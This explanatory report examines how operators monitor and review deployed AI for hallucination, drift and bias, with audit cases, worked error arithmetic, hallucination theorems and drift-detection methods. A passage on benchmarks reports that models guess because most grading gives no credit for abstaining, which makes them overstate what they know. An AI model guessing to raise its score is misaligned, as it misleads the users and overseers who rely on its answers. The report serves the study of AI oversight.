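# Limits of monitoring and human review for hallucination, drift and bias in deployed AI

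## What does it mean to manage hallucination, drift and bias as risks?

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to draft medical notes, summarise case files, sort job applications and answer customers. Many of these systems run on a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. Such systems can state falsehoods in fluent prose (hallucination), change in performance after release (drift) and treat groups of people unequally (bias).

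Once the system is in use, an operator's two main safeguards are monitoring and human review. In monitoring, people or software repeatedly measure the system's inputs, outputs or results. In human review, a person with the power to change an output checks it before or after someone uses it. Both can reduce the number of harmful failures, but neither eliminates them. Operators therefore treat these failures much as banks treat card fraud, by estimating how often it happens and what it costs, spending money to reduce it, and continuing to count what remains.

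### Three failures and the checks they need

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or that its sources do not support. AI scribes, which listen to medical appointments and draft the doctor's notes, can produce them. Ontario's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, gave competing vendors recordings of the same two simulated appointments, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. Some notes recorded that there were no masses, although nobody had discussed any. Nine of the 20 systems that the agency later approved fabricated something, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). This figure counts systems tested on two recordings, so it does not give an error rate per note. Anyone with the recording can find such an error by comparing the note with the conversation.

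Counts of hallucinations depend on how the term is defined. In the same test, 12 systems wrote down a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. The auditors classed this as "incorrect information", while *Trial Files*, a project that summarises clinical trials for doctors, counts any fabricated, incorrect or unsupported statement as a hallucination. Seventeen systems left out key details of the patient's mental health in at least one test. An omission is a separate failure, and a sentence-by-sentence check will miss it because every sentence in the note may be true. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), also treats the two separately in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), which lists omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies alongside hallucinations.

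Good writing is not evidence of accuracy. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had people score summaries by five AI models and by human writers on five-point scales. Summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human summaries on coherence, but the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' on informativeness and faithfulness to the source.

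Drift is a change after deployment in a system's inputs, in the world it describes or in the system itself that can alter its performance. Suppose an audit firm tests a tool that summarises clients' board minutes and finds it satisfactory in January. In June the supplier replaces the underlying model, and the summaries begin to leave out short items near the end of a meeting, although the firm has changed nothing. The tool's performance could also decline without an update if the firm took on clients whose minutes look different, or if a new accounting rule made a once trivial clause important. The FRC's guidance recommends a process for tracking updates by outside suppliers, and lists material changes to components as a reason to recertify a tool.

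A single summary cannot reveal drift, because a language model may give different answers to the same input on the same day. The operator needs a baseline, measured when the system worked acceptably, and a rule for how far later measurements may differ from it before someone investigates. Many operators have no baseline. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) gathered the views of US federal agencies and about 200 outside experts for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. One question participants raised was whether anyone had established performance baselines at all.

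Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people or in the errors it makes about them. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took 617 care records from a London local authority, made a second version of each with the person's gender swapped, and had language models summarise both. From one record, Google's Gemma model described a 78-year-old man with a complex medical history. From the same record with the gender changed, it described a 78-year-old lady living alone in a town house. Across all its summaries, Gemma used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, and "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference. Newer models have replaced both of these 2024 models, but the test's design still shows why bias is hard to see in use. A social worker reading about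 the lady in the town house has no reason to object, because the summary may contain nothing false and the worker never sees the version about the man. Even seeing both would prove little, since two runs of a model can differ by chance. It took hundreds of pairs to show that the summaries differed systematically by gender.

None of the three checks can replace the others. Rickman also searched the summaries for diagnoses that were not in the original records, and found 18 in about 1.6 million opportunities across all the models. Gemma mostly left things out of the women's summaries, so a perfect detector of invented diagnoses would have passed nearly everything it wrote.

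### The path from model to outcome

Consider a tool that writes 10,000 document summaries a month, of which 200, or 2%, contain a material error, meaning one serious enough to change what a reader decides. The 2% is an assumption, and a fairly kind one. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, puts published hallucination rates anywhere from 1.47% to 61.6%. The operator of the tool knows neither the figure of 200 nor which summaries are the bad ones. Each summary passes through five stages:

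1. The model writes it. Design choices and testing before release act here. In a worked example from the FRC, the tool splits board minutes into numbered passages and the model must cite a passage for everything it includes.
2. An automated check, often a second model, compares the summary with the document and flags suspect statements.
3. A human reviewer approves, corrects or rejects it.
4. Someone uses it, for instance to decide how much home care a person receives.
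5. An outcome follows. A patient comes back worse, a customer complains, or nothing visible happens.

Human review usually happens at the third stage, and sometimes after the fourth, when a person appeals or an auditor reopens the file. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, says supervision during live operation can matter most because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also warns that simply adding a person is unlikely to prevent harmful results. Operators may lack the time or expertise to challenge a system, or may fear being blamed if they override it and it turns out to be right.

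Monitoring draws on every stage of this path: the kinds of document coming in, the share of summaries that the automated check flags, the share that reviewers change, and the complaints that arrive months later. Reviewers can correct the summary in front of them, while monitoring rarely corrects anything already in use, but the operator can use it to decide whether to fix the tool, restrict it or switch it off. The operator also has to interpret the data. If reviewers change fewer summaries in March than in February, the tool may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading closely.

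Sometimes there is no signal. Guidelines told Ontario's doctors to review the notes that AI scribes produced, but the systems did not require doctors to confirm that they had. An operator of such a system cannot tell from its records whether the third stage took place.

### Counting what gets through

Counting errors requires a ground truth, the correct answer against which someone judges each output. For a summary, the obvious choice is the source document. *AgenticSum* (2026), a method for summarising clinical notes, labels a statement as hallucinated unless the note explicitly supports it, even if the statement is medically plausible. The choice of ground truth affects the result. In one of the five datasets that Liu and colleagues used, writers explain scientific work to a general audience. Human summaries in that dataset scored below the models' average when checkers looked only at the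 source. Their scores recovered when checkers accepted outside knowledge, because the human writers had added true background. For many other tasks, no document contains the answer. It may take years to learn whether a risk score was right, and Rao and colleagues quote researchers who describe ground-truth labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

Where a ground truth exists, a check can be judged by its sensitivity, which is the share of real errors it catches, and by its false alarms, which are correct outputs it flags as wrong. In tests of *CARE* (2026), an automated check for medical summaries, clinicians marked 83 sentences as hallucinated and the check flagged 73 of them, a sensitivity of 88%. The sample was only 46 documents, and the 83 sentences don't include any errors the clinicians missed. Sensitivity also means little without the number of false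 alarms, because a check that flags everything has perfect sensitivity.

Suppose the summarising tool has an automated check that catches 88% of the bad summaries and also flags 5% of the good ones. (Both figures are for illustration; a rate for sentences does not carry over directly to whole summaries.) A month then looks like this:

| | Bad summaries | Good summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 200 | 9,800 |
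| Flagged by the check | 176 | 490 |
| Not flagged | 24 | 9,310 |

The reviewers receive 666 flagged summaries, of which 176, about one in four, are wrong. Say they correct 150 of these and let 26 through. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, may partly explain why they miss some. Another 24 bad summaries that the check missed go straight into use without review. In total, 50 bad summaries reach a reader, one in every 200 that the tool writes. Those 50, with the harm they can do, are the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all safeguards have been applied.

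### Eliminating a failure and managing it

To eliminate material errors, the operator would have to keep all 200 from reaching readers. A person could compare every summary with its document. At ten minutes each, that would take about 1,670 hours a month, the work of ten full-time staff, compared with 111 hours for the flagged summaries alone. It would use up much of the time the tool was meant to save, and tired reviewers would still miss some errors. The operator could instead withdraw the tool, but workers also make errors without it. Rickman points out that care records can span decades, that practitioners cannot read all of them, and that people have come to avoidable harm because a worker did not know what a record contained.

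To manage one of these failures as a risk, an operator first estimates how often it happens and how much harm it does. Both estimates matter because a tool that makes fewer errors can still be more dangerous. A wrong meeting date may waste five minutes of a reader's time, while a wrong drug in a medical note may put someone in hospital. The operator then reduces the rate or the harm by improving the model's instructions or the checks, adding review, or narrowing the tool's uses, for as long as the gain justifies the expense.

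Someone then has to decide how much of the remaining error is acceptable, and official risk frameworks share this premise. The FRC's guidance does not require perfect accuracy before a firm certifies its tool for board minutes, though in that example auditors must still read the minutes themselves. It also allows a firm to tolerate more faulty outputs from a tool if the audit as a whole is less likely to go wrong than it would be with other procedures. That test is sensible, but operators can easily skip the comparison it requires. They can also accept a level of error without noticing that they have done so. Supply Ontario gave the accuracy of the notes 20 points out of 530 in its scoring, with a pass mark of 371 overall and no minimum for accuracy. As the Auditor General of Ontario observed, a scribe could have scored zero for accuracy and still won approval. The agency has since agreed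 to set minimum scores, though it defends the weights. The main objection to managing errors instead of preventing them is that the people who accept the remaining errors are seldom the people affected by them. The patients whose notes named the wrong drug, for example, would have had no part in Supply Ontario's choice.

The last task is to monitor the errors that remain, which can involve all three failures. If the summarising tool's 200 bad summaries a month became 300, with the same kind of documents and the same standard of checking, the operator would suspect drift. Bias could be present even if the total stayed the same. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 documents concern people who gave their statements in a second language, and 80 of the 200 errors fall on them. Their error rate is 8% and everyone else's is 1.3%, but an operator who counted only the total would see 2% every month.

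## Can hallucination be eliminated?

No developer has built a general-purpose language model that never hallucinates, and some researchers have published proofs that none can. These proofs don't show that people must live with false outputs, though other researchers and journalists often cite them as the reason. One proof concerns models that have completed only the first stage of their training, and another concerns questions that nobody may ever ask. A finished system can avoid many false statements by declining to answer when it is unsure. It then answers fewer questions, so the practical argument is largely about how many correct answers are worth giving up for fewer false ones.

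### Facts that appear only once

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to predict the text of a very large collection of documents. In post-training, developers adjust the base model, often by rewarding the answers that people prefer. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a calibrated base model will state falsehoods at a predictable rate, even if its training documents contain no errors.

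Weather forecasters are calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to the statements a language model generates. If the model is calibrated, the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, the same probability of appearing in real documents. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, because correcting systematically skewed probabilities would improve its predictions of text.

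The theorem covers arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays, which nobody could work out from other facts by following a rule. Some birthdays will be missing from the training documents, and the Good-Turing estimate gauges how often a new statement would contain one of them. The estimate is the share of statements in the collection that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday statements in a collection give a birthday that appears nowhere else in it, a statement removed at random has a 20% chance of giving a birthday that the remaining statements don't contain. A new statement from the same source should therefore also have about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that isn't in the collection.

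A calibrated model trained on this collection has to reflect that 20%. About a fifth of the birthday statements it generates will concern people whose birthdays it has not seen, and for each of them it has no way to tell the real date from 364 others. Nearly all of these statements will be false. The model therefore gets at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, although every document it learned from was correct. (The exact bound is slightly lower. It subtracts the model's miscalibration, a term that is tiny when possible falsehoods far outnumber facts, and a term that shrinks as the training data grows.)

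The rate depends on the kind of fact. If half of all posts about what somebody ate for lunch appear only once, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it describes. The theorem does not imply that a model will invent article titles, since the titles of published articles usually appear in many places, or that it will make mistakes in arithmetic, which follows rules. Yet models in 2023 were notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be one cause.

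Their proof assumes a world that does not change, at most one fact per document and no prompts from users. Real conditions may well produce more errors. The definition of truth is a more awkward simplification. The theoretical paper *Innovation* (2026) points out that the framework defines a fact as any statement the source of the documents can produce. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true.

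### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They start from the observation that generating a valid statement is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn from the same source as the training data, and half are errors picked at random. A base model can take this test if the examiner counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, namely one divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues proved that:

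error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − calibration gap

The proof covers the two mistakes a judge can make, accepting errors and rejecting valid statements. Each accepted error has a probability above the threshold, so if the judge accepts a tenth of all possible errors, the model generates errors at least a tenth of the time. If the judge rejects a tenth of valid statements, a calibrated model must place about a tenth of its probability on statements below the threshold, and nearly all of that probability falls on errors because they far outnumber valid statements. Valid statements and errors each make up half of the test, so each kind of mistake counts half as much there as in generation, which is where the factor of 2 comes from.

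The two corrections are usually small. A question about a birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the first correction is about 0.5 percentage points. The second, the calibration gap, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to everything above the threshold and the share of real text above it. If the model misjudges 10% of birthday statements, its error rate when generating birthdays will be at least 19% minus the calibration gap.

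This link lets researchers trace hallucinations to the ordinary reasons classifiers fail. Some of these go away with better models. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. A better model doesn't help when the question is about an arbitrary fact missing from the training data. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate from the share of questions whose answers appear exactly once in the training data. With a billion training examples and a share of 20%, their formula gives a minimum error rate of about 19%, before subtracting the calibration gap. With a million examples and the same share, the minimum is just under 8%, because the correction for sample size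 is much larger.

All of this applies to base models, the only models for which Kalai and colleagues say hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is a program that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know." Their bound implies that such a program must be badly calibrated, but a finished product need not reproduce the frequencies of its training text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the paper, Vempala added that post-training could in principle bring the rate down to zero.

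### The argument from computability

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes a broader claim. It treats a language model as any computer program that returns an output for every input, and truth as a function that assigns exactly one correct output to each input. A model counts as hallucinating if, however much training it receives, it gives an incorrect output for at least one input.

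The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a table that has a row for every model at every stage of its training and a column for every possible question. It then defines the correct answers so that they contradict the table's diagonal. The correct answer to question 1 is anything other than what model 1 answers, the correct answer to question 2 is anything other than what model 2 answers, and so on. Every model is then wrong on at least one question. If the correct answer to each question instead differs from the answers of all the models listed up to that point, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. Better data or a better design can't help, because any improved model is already in the table.

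Xu and colleagues build the truth out of the models' own answers, which makes this argument a weak guide to real systems. They show that no model could be right under every conceivable truth, but this does not mean that a particular model must be wrong about birthdays or drug doses. Abstaining does not help in their setting either, because they count "I don't know" as a hallucination unless it happens to be the one correct output, although most users would not.

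Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and prove a slightly stronger version, but dispute its practical importance. A model can fail on infinitely many questions that together are very unlikely to be asked. For example, if a model failed on every question longer than a million words, hardly any user would notice. They prove that developers can make the probability of hallucination as small as they like, given enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some advance knowledge of how long the inputs will be. They conclude that when a real model hallucinates, the cause is its data or its algorithm.

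That seems right as a reply to Xu and colleagues, but it gives an operator little reassurance. The proof assumes nothing about how one answer relates to another, so there may be no pattern for the model to learn, and it could need more data than exists. Rare facts may also stay rare, since Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data a constant share of items appears only once, however large the collection grows. Suzuki and colleagues also acknowledge that whether a small probability is negligible depends on the use.

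The survey *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) infers from the computability result that a model cannot rid itself of hallucination by its own reasoning, which makes retrieval (looking up documents before answering) and human intervention indispensable. There are good reasons to use both, but the theorem is a weak one because it gives no error rate. An operator therefore cannot use it to decide whether a tool needs a reviewer for every output or for none.

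### Source documents and search

The statistical theorems concern facts that a model has to recall, whereas a tool that summarises board minutes is given the minutes. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must make errors about a supplied document, because anyone who can check statements against the document can also filter out the false ones. The 2% error rate assumed earlier for the summarising tool would therefore reflect the tool's quality rather than a requirement of any theorem.

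Search extends the same advantage to questions that come without a document, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced hallucination. However, a search may find nothing definite, leaving the model to guess or abstain as before, and search does not help a model that miscounts letters. The model also has to search for the right thing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), an article by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives the example of a question about "MCP". A model without the relevant background might search for "Multi Client Persistence" when the user plainly means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software.

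### Why models guess

Finished models still make things up even though they can always abstain. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the tests developers use to compare their models. Most of these award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's score. For example, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point if it picks a date at random, and no chance if it abstains. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining.

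OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the effect by comparing two of the company's 2025 models on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. Ranking the models by correct answers puts the older one first, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

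As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. For a threshold of 75%, the deduction is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) If a model is right with probability p, its average score from answering is p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, which is positive only if p is above 0.75. At 80% confidence an answer gains 0.2 points on average, and at 60% it loses 0.6.

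Suppose a model taking a 100-question test is certain of 60 answers and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses whenever it is uncertain, it gets 72 right and 28 wrong on average. The usual scoring gives it 72 points, compared with 60 if it abstains on the uncertain questions. With a deduction of 3 points per error, guessing yields 72 − 84, or −12, and abstaining still yields 60.

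The right deduction depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which varies with the use and the user. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical for a general test to capture this, so they accept explicit thresholds even if they are somewhat arbitrary. An operator with one tool and one use is better placed to choose. It is harder to ensure that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 95% confident in its false answers will still give them when the deduction is large. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and noticeably less so afterwards.

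### Guessing and abstention in current models

Artificial Analysis runs a test that does penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The firm revised the test in October 2026, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists 3,000 questions. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no deduction for abstaining. This matches the rule of Kalai and colleagues with a threshold of 50%, since a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds. When the test appeared in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

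The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. In November 2026 the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). This does not mean that 59% of all its answers were false. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, gives rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

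For a more useful comparison, the table uses the published scores to estimate what happens in 100 questions. It replaces GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2, the only model with higher accuracy. The numbers are approximate, and some, including Fable's rate, are calculated from the scores the firm reports.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
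| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57% | 79 | 12 | 9 |

Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. Argon has a very low rate but abstains far more often. A model that refused every question would score 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has the third-lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list at 8%. The rate also depends on the questions. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon on the version of the test in use in September. But developers can sometimes reduce guessing without losing correct answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

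These results cannot test the theorem about facts seen once, because it concerns base models and testing it would require counting the facts in their training data. The results fit the view that post-training determines how much guessing remains. Rates for leading models released within months of each other range from 4% to 59%, which would be surprising if a common mathematical limit set the rate.

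Which model is best depends on how serious an error is. With one point off for each wrong answer, Fable scores highest, with 67 points to Argon's 46. With three points off, Fable, Carbon and Argon each score 42 or 43. With nine points off, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 90%, Argon scores 30 and Fable −29, though Fable might have abstained more if its instructions had stated that penalty. An operator for whom errors are that serious would choose Argon, and would need a person or another source to answer about half of the questions.

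## Can drift be detected without knowing the right answers?

Test scores describe one version of a model on one set of questions, and they may not hold once the system is in use. Checking real answers takes time and money, so many drift monitors instead look for changes in a system's inputs or outputs. These monitors can show that something has changed, but usually not whether the system now makes more mistakes. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that no method can in general determine this from unchecked answers without assumptions about the kind of change.

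### Three things that can change

Statisticians describe the cases a system meets with a joint probability, P(x, y). Here x is an input, such as a contract, and y is the correct answer for it. The joint probability is the product of two factors:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) × P(x)

P(x) is how common each kind of input is, and P(y|x) is how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input. The system is a separate function, f, that turns an input into an output. Its accuracy is the probability that f(x) equals y, so accuracy can fall if P(x), P(y|x) or f changes.

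All three could affect the audit firm's tool for summarising board minutes. New clients with unfamiliar minutes change P(x), which statisticians call covariate shift if the correct answer for each input stays the same. A new accounting rule changes P(y|x), which is called concept drift. A supplier's update, an edit to the model's instructions and a faulty server that corrupts the model's output all change f.

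### How input monitors work

Banks have long used the population stability index (PSI) to check whether this year's loan applicants resemble last year's. The operator sorts inputs into groups and compares each group's current share, a, with its share at the baseline, b:

PSI = sum over all groups of (a − b) × ln(a/b)

The index is zero if the shares are identical. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large change, but these thresholds have no fixed relation to accuracy.

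A two-sample test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The permutation test, for example, pools the old and new inputs, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and measures the difference between the groups each time. If 1% of the splits give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01. Operators often treat a p-value below 0.05 as drift. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test suits single numbers, such as the value of a contract, and measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For images or text, software can convert each item into a list of numbers and compare the old and new lists using maximum mean discrepancy.

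Suppose a tool reads leases and decides whether each one belongs on a company's balance sheet. At baseline, 70% of the leases are for property and 30% are for equipment, and the tool classifies 95% of each type correctly.

| | Share of equipment leases | PSI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30% | 0 | 95% |
| New clients arrive | 60% | 0.38 | 95% |
| The rule changes | 30% | 0 | 68% |

The new clients double the share of equipment leases. The PSI rises to 0.38, well above the usual threshold, but the tool is as accurate as before because it handles both kinds of lease equally well. In the last row, a new rule puts every equipment lease on the balance sheet, whereas the old rule kept them all off. The tool still answers "off" for 95% of them, so it is now right about only 5%, and its overall accuracy falls to 68%. The PSI is zero because the leases are the same. Monitoring the outputs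 would not reveal the drop either, because the tool gives the same answers to the same leases.

### Drift tests on hospital images

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, found a real case of a drift alert without a visible loss of performance. They tested a model that looks for 14 conditions, using 239,235 chest X-rays that a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario, took between 2016 and 2020. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. The average AUROC barely changed when COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, but a two-sample test on the images and the model's outputs detected drift after a delay.

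Kore and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor inputs as well as performance. A hospital that cared only about accuracy might consider the same alert a waste of time. It is hard to tell who would be right, because the "correct" diagnoses came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can corrupt labels produced this way. Averages can also hide losses in performance. When the researchers changed the mix of hospital sites in the sample, average scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual conditions were more likely to show a change.

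The tests needed a lot of data. With 4,000 images in each group, the combined test detected the change when patients aged 18 to 35 replaced 5% of the new sample. For patients aged 65 and over, the figure was 30%, and the researchers could not explain the difference. For men, it was 40%, and with only 500 images the test detected no change. A small hospital may take months to produce 4,000 chest X-rays.

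An input alert can also coincide with a real drop in performance. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks feeding tubes on X-rays. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test flagged a switch to another manufacturer's X-ray machines, and the model's performance also fell. Kore and colleagues therefore suggest using an alert to trigger a more demanding check against correct diagnoses. Somebody has to be responsible for that check, and *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends that hospitals name an owner and agree "stop rules" for withdrawing a model. It notes that many institutions have no lasting arrangement for monitoring.

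### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

Garg and colleagues show that even under ideal conditions, no test can distinguish harmless drift from harmful drift without assumptions about the shift. They suppose that the operator knows everything about the baseline, including the correct answers, and the exact distribution of the new inputs, but not the correct answers for those inputs. They prove that accuracy is then identifiable, meaning that the data fit only one value, if and only if the operator's assumptions leave just one possible P(y|x), whereas without assumptions any P(y|x) is possible.

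A simplified version of their example shows the problem. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have pneumonia. X-rays show a shadow in 90 of the ill patients and in 90 of the healthy ones, and a simple classifier calls everyone with a shadow ill. It is wrong about 100 patients, or 10%. Some months later, 500 of the next 1,000 X-rays show a shadow, up from 180, and nobody yet knows who is ill. At least three explanations fit:

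| Explanation | Healthy patients called ill | Ill patients missed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outbreak has made 500 patients ill, and the disease looks the same as before | 50 | 50 | 10% |
| The patients are different, but a shadow is as likely to mean pneumonia as before | 250 | 6 | 26% |
| A new scanner puts false shadows on 320 healthy patients | 410 | 10 | 42% |

The outbreak is an example of label shift, in which the share of each correct answer changes but ill and healthy patients look as they always did. The change of patients is covariate shift. An operator who knows which shift has occurred can calculate the new error rate by reweighting the labelled baseline cases, as long as the new inputs resemble cases in the baseline. But a method that gives the right error rate under covariate shift gives the wrong one under label shift, and Garg and colleagues prove that no single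 method works for both. Real X-rays contain more than a shadow, and the extra detail might expose a faulty scanner, but the proof holds for any kind of input. The operator needs outside information, such as news of an outbreak or a purchase order for a scanner, to tell which change has occurred.

Estimates can still be useful where the assumptions roughly hold. Garg and colleagues' method uses the model's confidence. If the model is right about 90% of labelled baseline cases, the method finds the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed. If only 80% of new cases exceed that level, it estimates 80% accuracy. On standard datasets, mostly of images, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. For the lease tool after the rule change, however, it would still estimate 95% accuracy, because the tool is as confident as before about leases it now gets wrong.

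### Late answers and altered outcomes

Some correct answers become known only after a delay. The US Veterans Health Administration uses a score called Care Assessment Needs to estimate each veteran's risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. It issues new scores every week, so by the time it can check one week's scores against what happened, it has issued about a dozen newer sets.

Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, applied the original risk formula to records from 2016 to 2020, covering more than five million veterans a year, and compared the scores with what happened to the veterans in the following months. Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, the share who went into hospital or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant an estimated 18,288 more people were wrongly marked as high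 risk. They found no significant drift before the pandemic.

Whether the score got worse depends on the measure. Its overall accuracy was 89.9% at both ends of the period, because most veterans are at low risk and the score classifies them correctly. In both years it also marked as high risk about 48% of the veterans who went into hospital or died. The share of veterans with these outcomes fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Since the score always marks the top tenth as high risk, more of those marks are wrong when the outcomes are rarer, even if it ranks people as well as before. The pandemic may also have kept some people out of hospital who would once have been admitted, in which case the outcome no longer measured quite the same thing.

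Input monitoring would have been a poor guide to repairing the score. Kolla and colleagues found large shifts in 19 inputs, including hospital stays, telephone consultations and blood test results. They rebuilt the score without the inputs they associated with the drift, but the new version's performance declined just as much as the original's.

Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome that people later use to judge it. Imagine a score that picks out 100 patients, 40 of whom would return to hospital if nobody intervened. Nurses phone all 100 and prevent half of the returns. The records now show 20 returns, so the score seems to have gone from 40% right to 20% right, although it is as accurate as before. If the hospital then retrains the score on those records, it will rate such patients as lower risk and may stop picking them out. Fraud detection has the opposite problem. If investigators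 open only the claims that a model flags, nobody labels the fraud it misses, and the model can get worse without any sign of it in the records.

An insurer can investigate some unflagged claims at random, but a hospital cannot so easily withhold help from patients it believes are in danger. It may instead have to record who received help and account for that when judging the score. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality prediction model* followed a model that estimates a patient's risk of death after surgery. Its AUROC was slightly but significantly lower in live use than in the original study. Clinicians had intervened in some cases because of the model's output, and any death they prevented would count as a wrong prediction. The mix of patients had also changed, so the AUROC alone cannot show how much of the decline,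 if any, was due to the model itself.

### Testing for a change in the system

A change in the system itself is easier to detect because the operator can keep the inputs fixed. If the same prompts produce systematically different outputs in June than in January, something in the system has changed. The operator can detect this without knowing the right answers.

Language models can answer the same request differently each time, which makes drift harder to detect. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compares probabilities instead of words. Before a model writes a word or part of a word, it calculates a probability for every candidate, and some suppliers disclose the highest of these. The method sends a prompt containing only the letter "x" several times, averages the logarithms of the probabilities for each candidate, and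 uses a permutation test to compare the averages from two dates. In laboratory trials on small models, it could detect one step of further training. Checking a model every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 and $332 for two existing methods.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial model services for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, disclose probabilities. For the others, *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes using prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two words, so that a small change in the model can switch its answer from one word to the other.

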